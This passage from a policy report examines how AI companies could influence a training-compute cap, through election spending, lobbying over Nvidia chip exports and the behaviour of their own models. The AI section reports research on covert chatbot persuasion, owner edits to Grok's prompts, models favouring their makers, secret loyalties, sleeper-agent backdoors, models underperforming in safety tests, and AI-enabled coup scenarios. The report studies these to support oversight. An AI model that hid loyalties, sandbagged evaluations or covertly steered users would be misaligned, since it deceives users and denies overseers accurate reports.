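Former politicians also lead campaigns directly. Kyrsten Sinema, once a pivotal US senator, and Garret Graves, a former congressman, launched the AI Infrastructure Coalition in late 2025, according to Quartz. Sinema had already spoken in favour of a data centre in Chandler, Arizona, where residents were worried about electricity bills and water. The city council unanimously rejected the project.

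Owners and chief executives may not need an intermediary. The executives who signed the White House accord in September 2026 dealt with the president in person. One expert described an executive at a major AI company whose many personal relationships gave the company a larger voice in policy debates. Another thought politicians sometimes adopt an executive's views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". These relationships can also involve money. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns a large part of xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election.

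Personal contact matters most where one person can decide, as with an executive order, a veto or a waiver. How much of it outsiders can see depends on the records. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. Nobody can count telephone calls this way, and even a registered meeting may have been about something else.

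### Information that only the company has

A regulator enforcing a cap would depend on developers for much of its information. A developer's staff know which jobs ran on which chips and what each job was for. They can also choose which test results to share and how quickly to answer questions. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of OpenAI, which published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

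A company can also steer an argument into technical detail, where it has better numbers. The former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Under a research cap, a developer could write a long analysis arguing that a project was narrow product development, and a regulator with two engineers might be unable to check it. But excluding companies would lead to worse rules, because regulators need their expertise.

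Public comments are a partial test of how much companies dominate the evidence regulators receive. Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. They conclude that the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone has little support. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not been peer reviewed. The study does not cover private briefings or confidential data, which a developer would probably use to argue for an exception.

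A citation to a public comment in a final rule is also weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Love analyzed 854 US federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to Tran and colleagues. Agencies often cite comments they are rejecting, partly to protect the rule in court.

### Election money in 2026

Election spending is the best-documented route of influence in the United States. Most of the AI-related money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of these committees fought each other over AI regulation in general, not over a compute cap.

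The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A complaint by the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) lists its donors up to April 2026:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | $50 million |
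| Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, its founders | $25 million each |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | $12.5 million each |
| Perplexity, an AI company | $100,000 |

Nearly all of this money came from investors and one executive's household, not from AI developers themselves. Leading the Future passed $10 million each to American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Leading the Future's non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, has reportedly paid social media influencers to promote the American AI industry and doesn't disclose how much it spends.

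Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. Even with that condition, the gift may free the non-profit's other funds for campaigning. Money from a developer and its executives can therefore also support more regulation, although critics would call that self-interested too.

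Meta set up its own committees in 2025, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Their spending on state races is not included in the congressional totals below. Birhane and colleagues name Mark Zuckerberg as a founder of Leading the Future, but neither he nor Meta is on the donor list in the complaint. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) notes that another group, Innovation Council Action, shares Leading the Future's aim of a single national framework.

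AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a public tracker cited by Stan. Sledge found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one person.

That person was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. He was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. By early May, Leading the Future's committees had spent $2.4 million on advertisements attacking him. According to Stan's figures, that total passed $8.1 million by the June primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, those sums slightly exceed Sledge's total. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

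Leading the Future's chosen opponent lost, although the group spent only about half as much as the other side. It is impossible to tell from one race whether its advertisements made the difference, and Lasher's victory did not obviously give the industry a friendlier vote. The larger aim may have been to frighten other legislators. Bores thought the campaign had drawn more attention to AI as an issue, which an industry opposed to regulation is unlikely to have wanted.

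### The Delaware companies

The committees' filings list their spending but reveal little about who did the work. The Campaign Legal Center said in a May 2026 complaint to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission about 94% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. The Center argues that they are shells meant to hide the real suppliers.

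By late October 2026 the amounts had grown to $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's reporting. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The commission lacked the quorum to act on the complaint, so nobody has ruled on it.

The main donors' names are public, but the allegation concerns hidden suppliers. Suppliers matter to an investigator because the filings would normally provide the first clue that the same consultant worked for a committee and a candidate, or advised an official who was drafting a cap. If the committee pays an intermediary instead, the filings no longer provide that clue.

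### What happened in November

By the general election the networks had become more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, as Stan reports. The competitive races went badly for candidates on both sides of the AI dispute:

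| Race | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against Buckhout later (Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules) | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |
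| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary (Public First) | Marques lost |

South Carolina's figure is a range because Stan's count differs from the one in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. White also found that AI and cryptocurrency committees together had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Cryptocurrency committees supplied most of that money, including more than $64 million in Ohio.

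These results are weak evidence of how many votes the money changed. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres helped them. All four losing candidates in the table were Republicans. Evans might have lost without Public First's spending, and Graham might have lost by more without Leading the Future's.

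A committee's overall win rate is even less informative. White describes a strategy of giving fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which makes the committee look powerful and may earn the winners' goodwill. These donations don't change who wins, but the recipients will be in Congress when a cap comes up for a vote, so the donations may be a better investment than money spent on close races.

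Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Money in reserve can influence a legislator who does not want to be targeted as Bores was, although White thinks the cryptocurrency industry's heavy defeat in Ohio has given legislators less reason to be afraid.

### From a donation to a changed rule

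*How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015) reports that many people think donations obviously influence policymakers, while most political scientists think they obviously don't. The disagreement persists because donors choose whom to support. If a company gives to legislators who already agree with it, they will vote its way whether or not the money had any effect. If it gives mainly to doubtful legislators and wins some of them over, its recipients may still vote against it more often than legislators who already agreed with it, so the donations will seem to have had no effect.

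Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a randomised experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A liberal campaigning organisation asked 191 members of the US House of Representatives, all from one party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen of the organisation's members had agreed to attend, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and described them to the other offices only as constituents.

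Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when the offices knew that the visitors were donors. Because the offices that knew were chosen at random, the donor label must have caused the difference. Kalla and Broockman suggest that people who give very large sums would get a hearing even more easily than these ordinary donors.

The experiment varied only what the offices knew about the visitors, not whether they had donated, and some offices may have taken the label as a sign that the organisation cared more about the bill. It also covered only one organisation, one party and one subject. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public-records requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors had better access. The results may differ because a clerk can answer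 a records request without taking up a senior official's time. The House experiment is closer to the case of a developer that wants to discuss a cap with a legislator.

Still, Kalla and Broockman measured meetings, not votes. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, access has little value in itself but makes more consequential actions possible, starting with the drafting of bills. A legislator who takes a meeting may do nothing afterwards, or may already have agreed with the visitor.

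Records of spending and access can show that a company tried to influence officials and had the opportunity to do so, but showing that it changed a policy requires evidence of what the officials would otherwise have done. In the first nine months of 2025, technology and AI companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying, according to figures in Quartz. Congress twice failed to pass a ban on state AI laws that year, and President Trump then issued an executive order challenging those laws. Looking only at Congress would suggest that the lobbying failed. The order suggests that it may have worked, but the president might also have issued it without any lobbying.

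For a compute cap, the most useful evidence would be a dated series of drafts with the reason for each change. If a draft limit rose from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a week after an investor met the minister, and the file contained no new safety evidence, that would be a strong lead. But if several university laboratories had asked for the same change a month earlier, and the regulator had already agreed to it in writing, the meeting probably made no difference.

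## Tracing influence through the AI systems themselves

Officials will probably write some of the drafts and briefings for a compute cap with help from models made by the companies it restricts. Under a cap on training, those companies can still sell the models they have already trained and change how those models answer.

A deployed model can affect policy by four routes:

| Route | What it needs | Effect of a limit on training compute |
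|---|---|---|
| Answers that shift users' political views | Many users who discuss the subject at length | Small |
| An owner's changes to the model's instructions | Control of a text file | None |
| Officials' use of the model to draft or analyse policy | A place in an office's daily work | None on existing models |
| Government dependence on one supplier | Work that is hard to move elsewhere | None; spare capacity could deepen it |

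### How far a chatbot can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

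The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with the control group, and xAI's Grok 3 moved them by 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The experiments also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
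| Sending the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with simply "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

A cap that stopped a developer from training a model with ten times the compute would therefore reduce the model's persuasiveness by less than two points, which the developer could recover by other means. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once a second model selected each reply from twelve that Llama had written. Training Llama had taken about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, below the level at which the treaty drafts would ban training, although the model that selected the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o. Writing twelve replies for each one sent also takes more computing per conversation, but a developer could use spare capacity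 from its customer service infrastructure.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people who had initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points, and nearly 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims.

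Later work extended these results. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders. But in most of this research, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted that many people would choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot.

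In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

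| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (not distinguishable from zero) | 21 |

The covert method failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Reaching more people would not have been enough, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among those who received the argument. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one.

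Users also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined developer might do better.

None of these experiments tested persuasion about limits on AI. The closest topic is basic income, because AI developers have taken an interest in it as a response to job losses and most people don't have firm views on it. A compute cap would probably come up even less often than basic income, which fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. A developer that tried to turn the public against a cap by dropping hints in everyday conversations would therefore probably achieve little.

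### When an owner changes the instructions

Chatbots usually work under a system prompt, a text that the company places before each conversation. The company can change it in minutes without retraining the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users normally cannot see the change and may mistake its effects for the model's own character.

The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review of changes and set up a monitoring team, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

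In early July, new instructions told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Musk has also intervened over individual answers. According to WUSF (2025), when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates.

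The New York Times tested the effect of these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. This method, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, can link a shift in the answers to a particular edit. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Editing the prompt changed Grok's politics, but not always in the direction Musk seemed to want. xAI also reversed some edits because the answers they produced were so offensive.

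These tests measured Grok's answers, not their effect on readers. Velez and colleagues tried covert instructions that were a milder version of the same thing, and they barely changed opinions.

### Models in government offices

Low exposure would not limit the influence of a model used by the people who work on a cap. An official defining capabilities research has to discuss the subject, and a slanted answer needs to reach only a few readers to have an effect.

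This kind of use is already common in Washington. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the US government signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. Some departments have given the leading models to all their staff, while congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public. Staff use them for background research, bill summaries and first drafts of memos, so the models affect which options and facts a legislator sees first.

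Suppose the regulator in charge of Orrin's cap receives 300 comments on a proposed definition, and an official asks Orrin's own model to summarise them. The summary opens with the costs to hospitals and leaves the safety arguments for the last paragraph. This could happen even if every sentence is accurate and nobody at Orrin intended it.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for this sort of favouritism. Finke and Casper had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies, and measured whether each company's models were unusually favourable to their own maker. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 is the theoretical maximum, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of favouritism for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

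One question was whether an accusation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. DeepSeek's model answered no and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic."

The experiment could not show why the favouritism occurs. A company might deliberately train it into a model, it might come from training on text written by employees, or a model might develop it on its own. The newest models from the four companies showed the least favouritism, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

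Forecasts about AI, which could affect how urgent a cap seems, show a less consistent pattern. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models respond to a post by estimating the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which company the post tagged. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3% higher when the post tagged Anthropic. Tagging OpenAI did not change the estimates of two GPT models, and tagging Google lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate by about 4%. An official's editing might remove slants this small, but if many offices use the same few models, those offices will all tend to receive the same slant.

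### When a government depends on a supplier

A government that relies on a developer's models has its own reasons to protect the developer. In June 2026, the US Justice Department sided with xAI in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. The plaintiffs allege that xAI ran the turbines without the necessary permits. The department argued that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security", because it could cut off power to AI that supports military operations.

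Techdirt, which reported the filing, attributes it to Musk's influence over the president. That may be right, and the military argument could still be sincere. Either way, a defence ministry could use the same argument to support a waiver from a compute cap.

Signing contracts with several companies does not prevent this kind of dependence. The Pentagon made agreements with four frontier developers in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. But if an agency builds its software around one company's model and trains its staff to use it, the other three contracts won't help much in a dispute with that company.

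FAI stresses that companies also depend on the government, which grants export licences for chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products agencies may buy. A developer might adjust its models to suit an administration without any official telling it to. A government can use this dependence to enforce a compute cap, but a developer could also offer such adjustments in return for a lenient cap.

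### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what much more capable AI could do. They write about the seizure of a whole state, but parts of their argument also apply to a company trying to escape a cap.

They start from the fact that even dictators need other people, who can refuse orders or expose them. AI that could do those people's work would remove this check. A model with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users while pursuing one person's interests. Once AI did most of a company's research, a chief executive could order it to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, with no engineers left to notice. Each generation could then pass the loyalty to the next, and governments and armies could end up using models that had it.

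Exclusive access would let a few people use models far stronger than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them, and if AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap. Executives could use the strongest model for political strategy, persuasion and finding legal loopholes. They could also make it underperform in safety tests to hide its capabilities from outsiders. Even a much smaller lead could help a developer fight a cap, if its private model were better than the regulator's at finding exceptions in a draft law.

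A limit on training compute helps here because it restricts how capable a model a developer can keep to itself. It helps much less against secret loyalties, because a small number of doctored training documents can be enough to implant a hidden trigger.

Researchers have demonstrated some parts of this scenario. In a 2024 experiment, they trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that it is already possible to train secret loyalties into models whose parameters anyone can download, and that auditors who only ask the model questions can miss them.

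Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This matches the researcher Simon Willison's finding in July 2025 that Grok was looking up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). But under the definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, someone must have created the loyalty intentionally, and the searches alone don't prove that. Also in July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

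No one is publicly known to have caught a company selling a model with a deliberately hidden loyalty, or a model passing one on to its successor. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, because it would take so much technical work that someone would notice. They expect this obstacle to shrink as AI takes over the work. Detection methods may also improve, but auditors could still have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models.

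### Prompts, tests, audits and suppliers

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders see an owner's edits and test their effect, as the Times did with Grok, but it does not reveal changes made in training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared answers about abortion from Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, and found that both the content of the answers and Grok's willingness to take a position had changed. Because the two releases were different models, their prompts alone might not explain the shift.

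Telling users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them also helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a UK experiment with 1,500 people in which chatbots changed fewer minds when people knew about the attempt. This protection depends on the company admitting what it is doing.

Outsiders can test a model for covert persuasion without relying on the company's honesty. The persuasion has to appear somewhere in the model's answers, so a tester who repeats the same questions every month can detect a change. *Don't Change My View* (2025) offers a method for detecting ideological steering in this way. The questions should include whether a compute cap on the model's own maker is justified, and whether the same cap on a rival would be.

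Testers also need to use real accounts. For CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions from their own accounts, with the memory feature on and off. The answers depended on who was asking, and a tester using only a new, empty account would miss this.

Auditors need deeper access to find hidden objectives. When researchers planted a secret goal in a model and challenged auditors to find it, only those with the model's parameters and training data succeeded. Counting chips to enforce a compute cap would not reveal such a goal. FAI also wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, because officials have little reason to look for bias in their own favour.

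Buying from several suppliers makes it easier to drop one of them and lets an office compare their models' answers. Forethought recommends it for military systems, and Finke and Casper advise researchers working on political subjects to use models from more than one company or none. This protects less when the subject is the cap itself, because all the leading developers may want the cap loosened and their models' answers could be slanted toward that. Orrin's regulator could check the summary against one produced by a model from a developer that the cap does not cover. It could also have someone read the comments, since there are only 300.

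## Did influence change the limits? The chip and model cases of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the US government loosened, lifted or put off several restrictions on AI after executives had spoken to senior officials. It let Nvidia sell chips to China that it had planned to block, ended export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony. A conversation that comes before a concession did not necessarily cause it. Five questions help to judge whether it did:

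1. Did the contact come before the decision? If it came afterwards, it cannot have been the cause.
2. Did anyone with an interest reach a person who could make or block the decision?
3. What reason did officials give, and did they have new evidence for it, such as a test result?
4. What else could explain the change? Trade talks, a lawsuit or a shortage of staff can all loosen a limit.
5. What would probably have happened otherwise? Useful clues include a finished draft that officials shelved, and the treatment of a similar company that did not lobby.

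An event is evidence of influence only if it would be less likely without that influence. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, and would meet the president in any year, so a meeting shortly before a decision proves little. It is better evidence if officials prepare a restriction for months and then shelve it a few days after a meeting.

Influence can also change some parts of a decision but not others. Lobbying may bring a concession forward or shape its terms, even if the government would have conceded something anyway.

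### Nvidia's H20: two reversals in four months

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with its performance reduced enough to stay legal. DeepSeek used some H20s, and after its chatbot caused alarm in January 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called for controls on the H20 too. Policy then changed direction several times:

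| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early April 2025 | White House puts planned H20 restrictions on hold |
| Later in April 2025 | White House announces H20 restrictions |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announces that the government will grant H20 licences |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to pay the government 15% of revenue from such sales |
| Late 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers |
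| January 2026 | US starts to consider H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | US tightens other chip rules; Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

In early April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. The H20 restrictions were ready to take effect within days. After the dinner, the White House put them on hold, according to two people who knew of the plan (Feng and Allyn, 2025, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*). One of them said Nvidia had promised new investment in American AI data centres.

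Nobody has established that Huang spoke to Trump that evening, although the finished plan, the offer and Huang's presence in the same room as the president look like strong evidence of influence. Another source told Feng and Allyn that the controls were delayed because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, had lost many staff, including the country's most senior expert on the subject.

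The hold did not last either. Before the end of April, the White House announced restrictions on the H20 and AMD's MI308. The dinner achieved at most a short delay, but even that could be valuable. Chinese companies had bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, about $1.2 billion a week, because they expected controls.

The July reversal mattered more. *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025) recounts that Nvidia had said the restrictions would cost it $5.5 billion, and that Huang and other technology leaders lobbied Trump to undo them. They argued that the limits hurt American companies in one of the world's largest markets and could push other countries towards Chinese AI. Soon after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences.

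Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave two reasons for the administration's position. He said that the H20 was part of a deal to obtain rare-earth magnets from China, and that it was better to have Chinese developers depend on American technology. The second reason is very close to Huang's, and the public record doesn't show whether officials learned it from him or already held it. The magnets are a good alternative to Huang's influence as an explanation, because a government that needed them would have had to offer China something.

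Neither reason addressed the purpose of the restriction, which was to keep the chips from strengthening China's AI and armed forces. Nobody presented new evidence that the H20 was less useful for strengthening either in July than in April. By this report's definition, the government weakened the limit, regardless of who persuaded it.

In August both companies agreed to pay the government, so the concession was not simply a favour to Huang. The agreement also gave the government a financial reason to keep granting licences.

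### The H200 and who wrote its terms

The H200 was a bigger concession, because it is a powerful chip for training advanced models as well as running them. Trump agreed to allow sales after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the change in licensing policy also followed months of lobbying by Huang, and describes the arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing. Eligible chips, made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

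Either the summit or the lobbying could explain why the government allowed the sales, but there is better evidence that Nvidia influenced the terms. On 2 December 2026, the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that a senior Commerce Department official had asked for help working out how Chinese companies could buy the chips. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports from the transcript that Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and worked their edits into a proposal for Washington. Teter also knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had ended up.

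The companies whose computing power the controls were meant to limit therefore helped edit the conditions through their supplier, without needing to lobby in Washington. Officials often ask an industry whether a rule is workable, and the edits may have been trivial. Comparing the proposal with the final licences would show how much the edits mattered.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, may also have applied pressure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Huang's lobbying and a president's promise to Xi would explain this equally well.

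The terms were generous. The US government approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could do the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about 11 hours.

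China received far fewer chips than the licences allowed, mainly because its own government limited imports. In July 2026, deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

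Huang has consistently defended the sales. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In December he argued that licensed sales preserve American influence and that restrictions could give Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Amodei thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips at all.

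Beijing's behaviour is a problem for Huang's argument. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build up demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's. If so, Chinese leaders agree with Huang that buying American chips creates dependence, which is why they will not let their companies buy many.

### Tighter rules in November 2026

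Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without saying why or for how long. Huang had resigned the week before over allegations of extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November, hours after Trump publicly called for it. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

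Two days before Nvidia's announcement, BIS released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Data centres anywhere now need a licence for advanced American chips if they will provide significant computing to companies based in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. The bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by between $44 billion and $62 billion.

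A government controlled by Nvidia would probably not have issued such a rule. But the drafting had moved away from BIS, the office that handled the H200 licences. The BIS press release (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, amid protests from the industry and American allies. For about 18 months, most of it remained in the regulations but had no effect. Non-enforcement weakened the limits, but the allies' objections explain that decision about as well as the industry's do.

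Critics have also accused Nvidia of influencing enforcement. In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, House Democrats opened an inquiry into what influence Nvidia had over that investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

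The evidence so far is thin. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects the allegations, most of which come from unnamed officials. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed the investigators and said Kessler had given permission to contact them. The investigators declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which was running a criminal inquiry. Nobody has announced charges.

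That record shows attempted access, but no decision that resulted from it. Better evidence may come from letters between Commerce and Nvidia, which a Republican senator has demanded and which would show what Commerce told the company. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang conceded during 11 hours of questioning that some Nvidia chips had reached China, but maintains that the company did not know.

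Together, the chip decisions are fairly strong evidence that influence weakened a limit. Huang had repeated access, officials gave reasons that matched Nvidia's, and the company helped draft the H200 terms. The trade talks could have produced some concession without any of this, but they seem less likely to have produced the same terms.

### Why the government restricted Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the government imposed a limit on Anthropic's newest models and removed it within three weeks. Companies tried to influence both decisions.

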